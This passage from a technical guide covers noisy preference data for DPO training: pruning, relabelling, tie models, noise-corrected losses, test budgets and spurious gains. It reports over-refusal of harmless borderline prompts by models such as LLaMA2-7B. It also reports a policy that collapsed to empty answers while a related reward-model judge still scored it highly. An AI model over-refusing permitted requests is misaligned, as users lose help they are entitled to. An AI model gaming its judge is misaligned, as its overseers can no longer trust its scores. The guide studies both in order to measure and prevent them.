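| Mathematics and code | 10,800 | 15% | 66% | 67% | 7,267 |
| Borderline refusals | 1,200 | 30% | 133% | 100% | 1,200 |

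With preference data, the reward model's measured error first needs correcting for wrong labels. These can make the model appear to do badly on a category, and the rule would then keep more of the worst data. Suppose 30% of the labels on borderline refusals are flipped, and the model agrees with 65% of all the labels in that category. By the earlier formula for a scorer's accuracy, it misranks (1 − 0.30 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.60), or 12.5%, of the pairs. Most of the apparent 35% error is label noise, so the category needs new labels more than a larger quota.

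Random selection within a category is also harder to justify for preferences than for images, because it doesn't filter out wrong labels. A reasonable compromise is to prune general chat by score and leave small boundary categories whole until someone has checked their labels.

### Build a boundary test set

A team can find out whether a cut has hurt borderline behavior only by testing that behavior directly. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a useful design that pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic, differing only in what the person wants. For example, one prompt might ask how to forge a ballot and the other how to recognise a forged one. A model gets credit for declining the first and answering the second. The test needs both kinds of prompt because a model that refused everything, or answered everything, would get full marks on one kind.

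The prompts have to be close to the model's refusal boundary. Pan and colleagues found that LLaMA2-7B refused 6.0% of the English prompts in an ordinary pool of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, and 61.3% of the prompts they had selected near that boundary. A test drawn from the ordinary pool would have missed most of the model's over-refusal.

The number of prompts depends on the smallest drop that matters. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), the required number is approximately:

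n = 7.85 · V / d²

Here d is the drop to detect, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where both values come from the normal distribution. If each model answers its own set of prompts, V is p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. For a fall from 80% to 75%, V is 0.16 + 0.1875 = 0.3475 and d² is 0.0025, so each model needs about 1,100 prompts. With only 240 prompts per model, the test could reliably detect only drops of about 11 points or more.

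Giving both models the same prompts is more efficient. V is then the share of prompts on which exactly one model is right. About 380 prompts are enough if that share is 12%, and about 630 if it is 20%. To detect a 5-point drop on harmful and harmless prompts separately, a team needs that many of each.

The 1,200 borderline pairs in the training data are a poor source for the test, because holding most of them out of training would do more damage than the cut. The team should write new prompts, check that none is a near-copy of a training prompt, and have experts decide the right behavior for each. If 10% of the answers in the test are wrong, a real drop of 5 points shows up as 4, and the number of prompts needed when using separate sets rises from 1,100 to about 2,000.

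The test should also include small changes of wording. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) notes that over-refusal benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench score each prompt on its own, so they can't show whether a harmless rephrasing turns an answer into a refusal. Rephrasings of the same request add less information than independent prompts when their results are correlated. With five versions of each request and a correlation of 0.5, a test needs 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as many prompts, so five versions count as about 1.7 independent ones. A test that needs 630 independent prompts would then need about 1,900, made from about 380 different requests.

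## Use ambiguous pairs without discarding them

A team can also keep its ambiguous pairs and change how the model learns from them. The right change depends on why the pairs are ambiguous. In this table, m is the implicit margin and ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) is the ordinary DPO loss, so ℓ(−m) is the loss with the label reversed.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Cause of ambiguity it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the chosen response | −(1/T) · log π_θ(y_w given x) | Two good responses that are nearly identical |
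| Tie model | −log P(tie) | Pairs that annotators call a tie |
| Label smoothing | (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) | Random mistakes |
| Noise correction | [(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε) | Random mistakes at a known rate |
| Margin loss | ℓ(m − τk) | Slight but real preferences |
| Soft label | pℓ(m) + (1 − p)ℓ(−m) | Lasting disagreement between people |
| Relabelling | ℓ(m) or ℓ(−m), whichever fits the new label | Annotator mistakes |

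T is the number of tokens in the chosen response, ε is the flip rate, k is the recorded strength of the preference, τ is a positive constant, and p is the share of annotators who prefer the chosen response.

### Fine-tune on the chosen response

Pang and colleagues propose MixDPO, which trains in two stages. The first runs DPO on the pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5, in order from the widest gap to the narrowest. The second fine-tunes on only the chosen response from each remaining pair. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the chosen response directly, so it avoids likelihood displacement. A wrong label also does little harm when both responses are good, because training on an answer rated 4.25 has almost the same effect as training on one rated 4.50. When both are bad, the model learns to write a bad answer whichever one is labeled as chosen.

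The table gives win rates in per cent for Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback. Before preference training, its length-controlled win rate was 3.73%.

| Method | Pairs sent to fine-tuning | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 9.37 | 16.77 | 20.4 |
| MixDPO, gap below 0.5 | 7,387 | 14.42 | 36.65 | 16.6 |
| MixDPO, gap below 1 | 18,653 | 6.48 | 25.47 | – |
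| MixDPO, gap below 1.5 | 30,653 | 3.80 | 2.61 | – |

MixDPO's gain of five points on AlpacaEval 2 is about three standard errors, but it is the best result from three thresholds tested on that same benchmark. The large gap between the raw and length-corrected win rates suggests that MixDPO produces long answers. On Arena-Hard, it scored 3.8 points below DPO.

Sending half the data to fine-tuning removed nearly all the benefit of preference training. Fine-tuning on every chosen response did even worse, with a length-controlled win rate of 0.27%. Pang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's chosen responses, which were collected for comparison, are poor examples to imitate. So the method works as a small correction at the end of a DPO run.

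The choice of pairs still matters a great deal. Replacing the most ambiguous tenth of the data with the next most ambiguous tenth lowered the length-controlled win rate to 8.72%, slightly below ordinary DPO. Choosing the pairs by a reward model's margin gave 7.05%.

One test compares fine-tuning on the ambiguous pairs with deleting them. Three runs began with the same DPO stage on the clear pairs. One then continued with DPO on the ambiguous pairs, one stopped, and one switched to fine-tuning on them. Switching gave a notably higher length-controlled win rate than stopping. MixDPO also beat DPO on Mistral-7B, by 7.67% to 5.14%. Mistral's score on GSM8K, a math benchmark, was 38.5% both before preference training and after MixDPO, but it fell to 30.5% after DPO and 28.5% after Selective DPO.

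### Model ties as ties

Chen and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry formula with older models that allow a third outcome. The Rao-Kupper model (1967) assumes that judges notice a difference only when it passes a threshold α:

P(chosen wins) = σ(m − α)

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) · σ(m − α) · σ(−m − α)

The Davidson model (1970) makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two responses' chances of winning. A constant ν sets how common ties are:

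P(chosen wins) = 1/D and P(tie) = 2νe^(−m/2)/D, where D = 1 + e^(−m) + 2νe^(−m/2)

Training minimises −log P(chosen wins) on clear pairs and −log P(tie) on tied ones. Chen and colleagues set α to log 3 in the Rao-Kupper model and ν to 1 in the Davidson model, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. At a margin of 2, the Rao-Kupper model gives the chosen response a 71% chance of winning and a 25% chance of a tie. The Davidson model gives 53% and 39%.

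If annotators marked such a pair as a tie, both losses would pull the margin back toward zero, with a weight of 0.67 under Rao-Kupper and 0.23 under Davidson. A team can set Davidson's ν and Rao-Kupper's α from its own data. If annotators mark a share t of equally good pairs as ties, then ν = t/(1 − t) and e^α = 1 + 2t/(1 − t). For t = 20%, ν = 0.25 and e^α = 1.5.

For the translation experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations of each sentence and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations made a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores made a tied pair. For summarisation, the tied pair was the one with the smallest implicit margin for each Reddit post, which gave about 14,000 tied pairs.

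Adding these ties made ordinary DPO worse. The two tie models produced translations and summaries of about the same quality as DPO on the clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the reference model. Keeping the ties with one of these models is therefore useful if the team wants to preserve the model's other skills.

Training with ties also helped the model recognise them. On held-out translations, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs identified 33% of the tied pairs under the Rao-Kupper rule, while the Rao-Kupper version trained with ties identified 72%. However, accuracy on clear pairs was lower with the Rao-Kupper version, at 75% compared with 87%. Ordinary DPO also strongly favoured some translations over equally good ones. Its margins on tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper version. All these ties came from automatic scores, so some of the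 summarisation ties may have had a clear winner that the scoring model did not detect.

If a prompt has more than two responses, a team can drop a tied comparison and still keep both responses. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) arranges the responses to each prompt in layers of equal quality. A pair from the same layer adds nothing to the loss, but each response is still compared with those in better and worse layers.

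### Correct for a known flip rate

Label smoothing and noise correction both treat every label as having the same probability ε of being wrong. Suppose the rainwater pair has a margin of 0.5 and 20% of labels are flipped (ε = 0.2). If the pair's label is correct, the smoothed loss is 0.8 × 0.474 + 0.2 × 0.974 = 0.574, and the corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.474 − 0.2 × 0.974) / 0.6 = 0.307.

| Loss | Label right | Label reversed | Average with 20% reversed |
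|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.474 | 0.974 | 0.574 |
| Label smoothing | 0.574 | 0.874 | 0.634 |
| Noise correction | 0.307 | 1.141 | 0.474 |

The corrected loss averages 0.474, the same as DPO would give if every label were right. Over many similar pairs, the effects of the flips therefore cancel, and the model learns the margin it would have learned from clean data. Smoothing stops the model from becoming too confident but does not remove the effect of the flips. The smoothed loss on a single pair is lowest at a margin of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, so training reduces any larger margin.

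Once the model has learned a pair, the two losses push its margin in opposite directions. At a margin of 3, where ordinary DPO pushes the margin up with a weight of 0.05, smoothing pushes it down with a weight of 0.15 and noise correction pushes it up with a weight of 0.38. The upward push from noise correction never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.33 here, and the loss has no lower limit. A model that can memorise its whole dataset will keep widening every margin, including those with wrong labels. Noise correction therefore suits large datasets with many similar pairs, and a team using it should stop training early.

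Neither loss is designed for ties. With ε at 20%, the smoothed loss on a single toss-up is lowest at a margin of 1.39, though the right margin is zero. Noise correction has the same average effect as DPO on toss-ups, but each label moves the model further than it would under DPO.

The evidence for smoothing is poor. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared smoothed DPO with ordinary DPO for three models trained on UltraFeedback, using seven sets of prompts. The smoothed version won more than half of the comparisons in only three of the 21 cases. Gao and colleagues had also found almost no effect.

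### Record how strong the preference is

Both of those losses treat slight and strong preferences alike. A margin loss, ℓ(m − τk), sets a wider target margin when annotators marked a stronger preference. With τ = 1 and a current margin of m = 0.5, the next update weights a slight preference (k = 1) by 0.62 and a strong one (k = 3) by 0.92. The slight preference still contributes to training, but its weight falls off at a smaller margin.

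The target margin has to vary with the pair. SimPO uses one target margin, γ, for all pairs, and *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing it. On data with small gaps, raising γ from 1 to 6 cut a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 49.5% to 3.2%. On data with large gaps, the same change moved the win rate only from 30.2% to 31.5%.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) adds a scale q for each prompt, which makes the loss ℓ((m − τk)/q). An unclear prompt gets a larger q and so gentler updates. In the example, raising q from 1 to 2 lowers the weight for the slight preference from 0.62 to 0.28. One pair per prompt is too little to estimate q, so a small network predicts it from features of the prompt. The network learns from five auxiliary policies, each trained on four fifths of the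 data. Training these policies takes as much compute as four passes over the dataset.

Their best version also divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. It won 68% and 65% of comparisons with DPO on two sets of prompts, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 21.6%, against 16.4% for DPO. These results combine the effects of strength, scale and length, so they don't show how much the recorded strengths contributed. Khorasani and colleagues warn that q may reflect the auxiliary policies' own errors.

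Soft labels record how annotators split. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) points out that an ordinary label sets a target of 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one, which hides weak preferences and ties. If three of four annotators prefer a response, the soft label p is 0.75 and the loss is lowest at a margin of log 3, or 1.10. A two-two split gives a target margin of zero. A four-zero split would give an infinite target margin, so it is sensible to add one imaginary vote to each side, which makes p 5/6 and the target margin 1.61.

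Soft labels are the natural choice for pairs like the gold-or-silver necklace. They also keep minority views that a majority vote erases. Ali and colleagues found that average ratings worked better than majority votes, which also favors soft labels, but that result doesn't show whether soft labels work better than deletion.

Scores from a single judge can replace the votes if they are on the right scale. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) uses a language model to score each solution to a problem from 0 to 1, and takes the difference between two solutions' scores as the Bradley-Terry margin. A solution with sound reasoning and one arithmetic slip gets about 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets about 0.2. But the largest possible margin is 1, and σ(1) is only 73%, so even a perfect solution paired with a worthless one would look contested. A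 team should multiply such scores by a constant fitted to human labels.

Mohsin and colleagues deliberately kept pairs with differences below 0.15, which made up a quarter of the pairs in their second training stage. Each pair compared two solutions that used the same strategy, so a small difference reflected how well the model had carried out that strategy. Their full method raised reasoning accuracy by up to 6.6 points, though several other parts could have produced the gain.

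### Relabel the pairs

If annotators make independent mistakes at a rate e, a majority of three is wrong when two or three of them are wrong:

3e²(1 − e) + e³

If each label is independently wrong 16% of the time, the majority of three labels is wrong 6.9% of the time. Every pair already has one label, so the team can buy a second for each pair and a third only where the first two differ, which happens 27% of the time. That is 1.27 new labels per pair, or about $8,500 for 10,000 pairs at $0.67 a label.

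For a true tie, e is 50% and the formula also gives 50%, so the majority label is as random as a single label, though it looks more trustworthy. All three annotators will agree on a quarter of true ties by chance.

Three votes per pair can't show whether disagreement comes from mistakes or toss-ups. In the earlier example, 73% agreement between two annotators could come from mistakes on 16% of labels or from toss-ups on 54% of pairs. Three annotators would be unanimous on about 60% of pairs in both cases, yet relabelling would fix most of the errors in the first case and none in the second. With five annotators, the unanimous shares would differ slightly, at 42% and 49%. Letting annotators mark ties is a much cheaper way to distinguish the two cases.

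### Deletion, reversal and reweighting on the same data

Yeh and Li (2025) ran the most direct comparison of deleting suspect pairs with reversing their labels in *Clean First, Align Later*. They used five ways of finding suspect pairs on four datasets, trained Llama-3-8B on each resulting dataset, and scored its responses with a separate reward model. Deletion did better in 16 of 20 comparisons. The table shows the average scores for their strongest detector, a majority vote of six public reward models, and for noise-corrected DPO.

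| Training | HH | UltraFeedback | SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| DPO, suspects deleted | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| DPO, suspects reversed | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Noise-corrected DPO, all pairs | 4.24 | 3.66 | 4.90 | 5.81 |
| Noise-corrected DPO, suspects deleted | 5.39 | 3.79 | 6.04 | 6.16 |

Deletion helped under both losses, and noise correction was worse than plain DPO on every dataset, with or without deletion. The benchmark included no comparison with random deletion, so some of the benefit may come from training on fewer pairs. The SafeRLHF scores also look unstable, since deleting only the pairs that all six reward models rejected gave 3.27, while the larger deletion in the table gave 8.48.

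Yeh and Li think reversing the labels of suspect pairs failed because of the kind of prompts those pairs contained. They read 50 suspect pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many of the prompts were greetings, vague questions or requests that lacked the necessary information. Both responses to such a prompt tend to be generic or invented, so neither label is useful.

Reversing labels is also worthwhile only if the reversals are right much more than half the time. In the earlier example, 56% of the labels that conflicted with the reward model's scores were wrong. Reversing them all would leave 13% of the final labels wrong, while deleting those pairs would leave only 3%. The Skywork team did benefit from reversing labels, but its pipeline relied on people who checked pairs under a strict protocol.

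Cho and colleagues let the policy decide during training. Their method, PLC-DPO, compares each pair's implicit margin with the recent average and turns the result into three weights that add up to 1:

L = q_clean · ℓ(m) + q_flip · ℓ(−m) + q_tie · log(1 + e^|m|)

A large positive margin puts most of the weight on the original label, and a large negative margin puts most of it on the reversed label. When the margin is near the average, some weight moves to the last term, which is lowest at a margin of zero. Training starts with ordinary DPO and gradually phases in the new loss, most strongly for pairs where one weight is much larger than the others.

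They compared it with ROPO, which combines filtering with a noise-tolerant loss, and RE-PO, which reweights the original and reversed labels. The table gives win rates in per cent against DPO trained on the same data, for a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers randomly reversed some of the labels in Nectar and ORPO-mix, two fairly clean datasets.

| Method | Nectar: original | 20% reversed | 30% reversed | ORPO-mix: original | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
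|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROPO (filtering) | 25.9 | 56.5 | 69.3 | 50.3 | 62.0 | 68.7 |
| RE-PO (reweighting) | 46.0 | 49.4 | 55.1 | 49.2 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| PLC-DPO | 50.0 | 56.5 | 72.3 | 50.9 | 60.5 | 69.5 |

At high flip rates, filtering and PLC-DPO did about equally well, and both clearly beat reweighting. On clean data, PLC-DPO matched ordinary DPO, but filtering badly hurt the model on Nectar. A reward model judged these comparisons. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged responses to 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts from models trained on UltraFeedback, PLC-DPO beat DPO 56.75% of the time and ROPO beat DPO 56.5% of the time.

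PLC-DPO improved with model size. On UltraFeedback, its average win rate against DPO was 54% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 63% for one with 7 billion. Cho and colleagues suggest that larger models produce more reliable margins. In a test with the smaller model, removing the reversal term lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, and removing the tie term lowered it only to 57.6%.

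The tie term mattered more when there were more ties. When the researchers replaced 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% to 68.5%. RE-PO, which has to treat one response in each pair as better, reached 51.6%.

However, the policy is unreliable at detecting reversed labels on pairs that are hard for it. When 20% of UltraFeedback's labels were reversed at random, the weight q_flip separated reversed pairs from the rest fairly well, with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. When the reversals were on hard pairs instead, the score was 0.29 with 5% of labels reversed and 0.49 with 20%. At 5%, the method gave more reversal weight to untouched pairs than to reversed ones.

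## Run the comparison and read the result

A team that has money for labels can choose between pruning, relabelling and collecting by training one model on five versions of its dataset.

| Training set | Contents | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | All existing pairs | – | – |
| Pruned | The pairs that survive the cut | Full | The total effect of pruning |
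| Random | A random sample as large as the pruned set | Pruned | The value of the selection rule |
| Expanded | All existing pairs plus new ones | Full | The value of new pairs |
| Relabelled | All existing pairs, some with fresh labels | Expanded | The value of repairing labels instead of adding pairs |

The full, pruned and random sets need no new labels, so the team should train on them before buying more. If the models trained on the pruned and random sets beat the one trained on the full set by the same amount, the selection rule contributed nothing, and a shorter run on all the pairs might do as well.

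### What to hold fixed and what to tune

Every run should start from the same model and use the same loss, batch size, test prompts and judge. The team should tune the learning rate and the number of updates separately for each training set, with the same number of trials for each. Using one setting for all of them favors whichever dataset that setting happens to suit.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a small change is enough to reverse a result. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on two versions of a web dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The looser version won at one learning rate and lost at a slightly higher one. They explain this with an approximation for a single training step:

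change in validation loss ≈ −η (g_val · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

Here η is the learning rate, g is the gradient on the training data, g_val is the gradient on the validation data, and H is the curvature of the validation loss. Suppose g_val · g is 1 for dataset A and 0.8 for dataset B, and gᵀHg is 4 for A and 1 for B. At η = 0.1, A lowers the loss by 0.080 and B by 0.075. At η = 0.2, B lowers it more than A does, by 0.14 compared with 0.12.

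With batches of 128, one pass takes 469 updates on the full set of 60,000 pairs and 352 on the pruned set of 45,000. In each run, the team should save the model at regular intervals and pick the version that does best on development prompts that are not in the final test. Otherwise the pruned set may win only because the run on the full set went on too long.

Each training set also needs several runs with different random seeds. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, win rates had a standard deviation of 1 to 3 points across three seeds on harmlessness prompts, with a strong reward model as judge. If s is that standard deviation and d is the difference to detect, the formula used earlier for test prompts gives:

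runs per training set = 7.85 · 2s² / d²

With s = 2, a team needs 7 runs per training set to detect a difference of 3 points and 63 to detect a difference of 1 point.

### A budget of $50,000

Suppose a team has 60,000 pairs and $50,000, and a label costs $5. The team can buy 10,000 new pairs, or three fresh labels on each of 3,333 old ones. As in the earlier example, 16% of the labels are wrong, and a reward model misranks 13% of the pairs, so it contradicts 25% of the labels. Pruning drops all of these suspect pairs, and any relabelling starts with them.

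To compare the options, we can treat n labels with a flip rate of e as equivalent to n(1 − 2e)² clean labels. The last column uses the √(log M) curve to convert that number into win rate for the hypothetical team whose win rate rose by 6 points between 7,500 and 60,000 pairs.

| Training set | Labels bought | Pairs | Wrong labels | Equivalent clean labels | Predicted change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
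| Full | 0 | 60,000 | 16.0% | 27,700 | – |
| Pruned | 0 | 45,100 | 2.8% | 40,200 | +1.0 |
| Random | 0 | 45,100 | 16.0% | 20,900 | −0.8 |
| Expanded | 10,000 | 70,000 | 16.0% | 32,400 | +0.4 |
| Relabelled, three labels on 3,333 suspects | 10,000 | 60,000 | 13.3% | 32,400 | +0.4 |
| Relabelled, one label on 10,000 suspects | 10,000 | 60,000 | 9.3% | 39,700 | +1.0 |
| Pruned and expanded | 10,000 | 55,100 | 5.2% | 44,300 | +1.3 |

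Pruning gains more here than buying $50,000 of new pairs, and doing both is best. Relabeling 10,000 suspect pairs once each is much better than relabeling 3,333 three times each. The old labels on suspect pairs are wrong 56% of the time and a single fresh label is wrong 16% of the time, so one fresh label per pair is enough to remove most of the errors.

Once the team has dropped the suspects, relabelling one and putting it back has the same value in this calculation as buying a new pair. Relabelling requires only a label, while a new pair also requires a prompt and responses. However, annotators will probably make more mistakes on the suspects, and the responses in a new pair can come from the current policy.

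The numbers of pairs and labels follow from the budget. The other columns depend on these assumptions:

- Every label costs the same. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) points out that some pairs are harder to label than others. The annotators who worked for Liu and colleagues took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair.
- Fresh labels are wrong as often as old ones. If $5 bought labels that were wrong only 5% of the time, the expanded set would be worth 35,400 clean labels, which is still less than the pruned set.
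- The reward model and the annotators make independent mistakes. A shared bias would reduce the benefit of pruning.
- Every pair has a right answer and is equally informative. Suspects that the reward model misranks may teach more than other pairs, in which case pruning loses more than the table shows.
- The curve that Aouad and colleagues fitted to best-of-N selection also holds for DPO.

The assumption that the suspect pairs have right answers is the easiest to test. For $2,500, the team can have two people independently label 250 of them. If the assumption holds, the two should agree about 73% of the time. Agreement near 50% would mean the suspects are mostly toss-ups and relabelling them wastes money. The share of old labels that the new annotators reverse is a much weaker test, because it would be 54% in the example and 50% for toss-ups.

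### When the preferred choice changes

If the reward model misranks a share s of the pairs, pruning leaves the equivalent of this many clean labels per original pair:

(1 − e − s)² / (1 − e − s + 2es)

The full dataset has (1 − 2e)² per pair. Setting the two options equal gives the price below which adding $50,000 of new pairs to the unpruned dataset beats pruning alone. This assumes the new pairs have the same flip rate as the old ones.

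| Flip rate | Reward model misranks 13% | Reward model misranks 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Any price | Any price |
| 10% | $5.09 | Any price |
| 16% | $1.85 | Any price |
| 25% | $0.67 | $2.38 |

"Any price" means pruning gains nothing, so even a few new pairs are better. With the better reward model and labels at $5 each, pruning is better once the flip rate passes about 10%. Liu and colleagues paid between $0.10 and $0.70 per pair, and at $0.70 pruning is better only above about 25%. With the weaker reward model, pruning doesn't help until the flip rate passes 16%. Liu and colleagues' annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, so 10,000 would take about a month.

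Experiments on other kinds of data support buying one label per example. In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) compared methods using 12,000 labels each on four language tasks. Labelling 12,000 examples once beat labelling 4,000 examples three times on every task and model. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the average scores were 58.7% and 56.9%. The average on that task rose to 59.1% when they labelled 10,000 examples once and used the other 2,000 labels to recheck the 1,000 examples with the highest loss. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) also favors labelling many examples once, if the annotators are good enough.

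Relabelling becomes more valuable as noise rises. *ActiveLab* (2023) simulated annotators on a robot-navigation task and concluded that relabelling was vital above 20% label noise. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) adds that rechecking the examples most likely to be wrong works better than rechecking at random. These tasks have clearer right answers than preferences do, so the results apply to mislabelled pairs but not to pairs where neither response is clearly better.

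### What the experiment costs

Djuhera and colleagues report 11 GPU-hours for training an 8-billion-parameter model on TuluDPO's 270,000 pairs. That is too fast for one GPU, so the figure probably counts hours on their eight-GPU machine. If so, one pass over 60,000 pairs takes about 20 GPU-hours, or $60 at a hypothetical $3 per GPU-hour.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Three learning rates and five final seeds for each of five training sets (40 runs) | $2,400 |
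| Scoring with an outside reward model | $15 |
| An AI judge for 40 models on 1,000 prompts each, in both orders | $520 |

The total is about $2,900, or 6% of the budget. Scoring by validation loss with six scoring models would raise the $15 to $225, which is still no more than the cost of 45 labels.

With five seeds, the team can detect differences of about 3.5 points, which is enough for an effect as large as many published gains from pruning. Confirming the 0.4-point effect predicted for 10,000 new pairs would take almost 400 runs per training set. The team should therefore measure the effect of pruning directly and estimate the effect of new pairs from a curve.

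### Pilot curves

A team can draw that curve from the pairs it already has. It trains on a quarter, half and all of them, with and without pruning, and plots the win rate against the number of pairs before pruning, since it pays for all of those. Aouad and colleagues' design is a good one to copy. Each of their larger datasets contained the smaller ones, and the runs with noisy labels used the same starting model, order of comparisons and test responses as the clean runs.

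If the scorer learns from the dataset, the team must retrain it for each dataset size. A scorer trained on all 60,000 labels would give the pruned quarter an unfair advantage.

Suppose the win rates come out like this:

| Pairs before pruning | Unpruned (%) | Pruned (%) | Lead from pruning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 14.0 | 17.0 | 3.0 |
| 30,000 | 16.2 | 18.0 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 0.7 |

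Pruning's lead shrinks by about 1.15 points with each doubling, so the curves should cross near 92,000 pairs. Buying 10,000 new pairs would bring the team to 70,000, where pruning would still lead by about 0.4 points. If the team could afford to double the dataset, it should expect to do better without pruning.

If the lead grows with the dataset, more data from that source is adding errors that don't cancel, so the team should keep pruning and look for a different source.

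Crossing points are uncertain, though. With five seeds per data point and a standard deviation of 2 points, the fall in the lead from 3.0 to 0.7 has a standard error of 1.8, so the fall could be due to chance. Running 25 seeds per data point would reduce the standard error to 0.8. The extra seeds are cheapest at the small sizes, where a run on 15,000 pairs costs about $15.

### Small models as a guide to large ones

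A pilot on a small model takes even less compute, but it can lead a team to prune too much. Applying the best cut for Gao and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model to their 14-billion-parameter model would discard an extra 17% of the dataset.

Side effects also differ between models. The same cut lowered Mistral-7B's GSM8K score by 16 points and Gemma-2-9B's by less than one. These are different model families, so size may not be the reason.

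Learning rates add another source of error. Wang and colleagues ranked 23 pretraining datasets with their 125-million-parameter model and compared the result with the ranking from a billion-parameter model tuned separately for each dataset. The two rankings disagreed badly when the small model used a common learning rate. When its learning rate was at least 30 times lower, their correlation was above 0.95. At such a small learning rate η, the η² term almost disappears and only the match between the gradients matters.

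That remedy may not work for DPO. With a tiny learning rate, the policy barely moves from the reference model, so every pair keeps nearly the same weight in training. Harm that builds up later, such as likelihood displacement or the growing weight of wrong labels, would not appear. It is safer to tune the learning rate for each dataset and run the pilot at two model sizes. If pruning's advantage is smaller on the larger model, the team should compare the full and pruned sets again at the final size.

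### False wins

A pruned set can appear to win for reasons that have nothing to do with better training data.

| Cause | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | The raw win rate rises more than the length-controlled one | Prune within bands of length difference |
| A judge related to the scorer | The gain shrinks under an unrelated judge | Use an unrelated judge and check it against people |
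| A retained fraction tuned on the test | The gain shrinks on new prompts | Choose the fraction on separate prompts |
| A weak baseline | The gain shrinks when the full set gets its own tuning | Tune every set equally and include a random one |
| An average that hides a loss | Some categories fall while the average rises | Report every category and every seed |

Length accounts for about 4 of the 16 points that Mistral-7B gained in raw win rate from Selective DPO, as described earlier.

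*Random Is Hard to Beat* reports an extreme case of a judge too close to the training signal. The reward model Beaver-7B labelled the training pairs for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and also judged the result. The average answer shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 updates, and by update 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate against the starting model was still above 70%. The prompts tested harmlessness, so Beaver-7B may have scored empty answers highly because they are harmless. This was online DPO, but pruning carries the same risk when one reward model both selects the pairs and judges the trained model, because its biases affect both steps.

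### Correcting an AI judge

Even an unrelated judge makes mistakes. If it gives the wrong verdict at random on a share j of the prompts, a true win rate of w appears as:

j + (1 − 2j)w

With j = 20%, a true win rate of 55% appears as 53%. Random mistakes therefore make real differences look smaller, and the test needs almost three times as many prompts to detect them. Biased mistakes are worse because they can create a difference where none exists. Showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders, and counting a tie when the verdict changes, removes most of the bias toward one position but leaves the bias toward length or style.

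People can correct the remaining bias by judging a random sample of the same prompts. Suppose the AI judge picks the pruned model's answers on 58% of 1,000 prompts. On a random sample of 500, people pick them 51% of the time and the judge picks them 57% of the time. The corrected win rate is 58 − (57 − 51) = 52%. If people and the judge disagree on a quarter of the prompts, this estimate has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the apparent win could easily be a tie. At $5 each, the 500 human verdicts cost $2,500.

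### Tuning, baselines and averages

Using the test questions to choose the retained fraction, as Gao and colleagues did, inflates the result. Suppose a team tries five fractions that are equally good, and each result has an independent error of 1.4 points. On average, the highest-scoring one will look 1.6 points better than it is.

Djuhera and colleagues took a similar risk when they revised UltraMix after seeing results on the 14 benchmarks they later reported. A gain on all eight models is unlikely to be chance, but the recipe may still suit those benchmarks better than others.

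The choice of baseline can change whether a filter appears to help. When Djuhera and colleagues removed the pairs in TuluDPO whose labels a reward model contradicted, Llama's average rose from 54.0 to 54.9. When they built a mixture from all five datasets using only that filter, the average was 51.7, below unfiltered TuluDPO. This second comparison changes the source of the pairs as well as the filter. To measure a filter's effect, a team has to compare filtered and unfiltered pairs from the same pool.

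Uneven tuning can also put a baseline at a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues tried five learning rates for Selective DPO but compared it with scores for ordinary DPO taken from other work. Djuhera and colleagues were more cautious and trained Llama and Qwen with the settings used by the project that released TuluDPO, which should favor TuluDPO over UltraMix.

An average can also hide losses on individual tests. UltraMix's first version raised Llama's average across 14 tests by 0.2 points, but the gain came entirely from TruthfulQA. That score rose by 4.7 points, which adds 0.33 to the average, so scores on the other 13 tests fell slightly overall. The losses included 1.0 point on following instructions, 1.4 on competition mathematics and 1.6 on a coding test. The boundary test set belongs in the per-test results too, since few public benchmarks contain many borderline requests.

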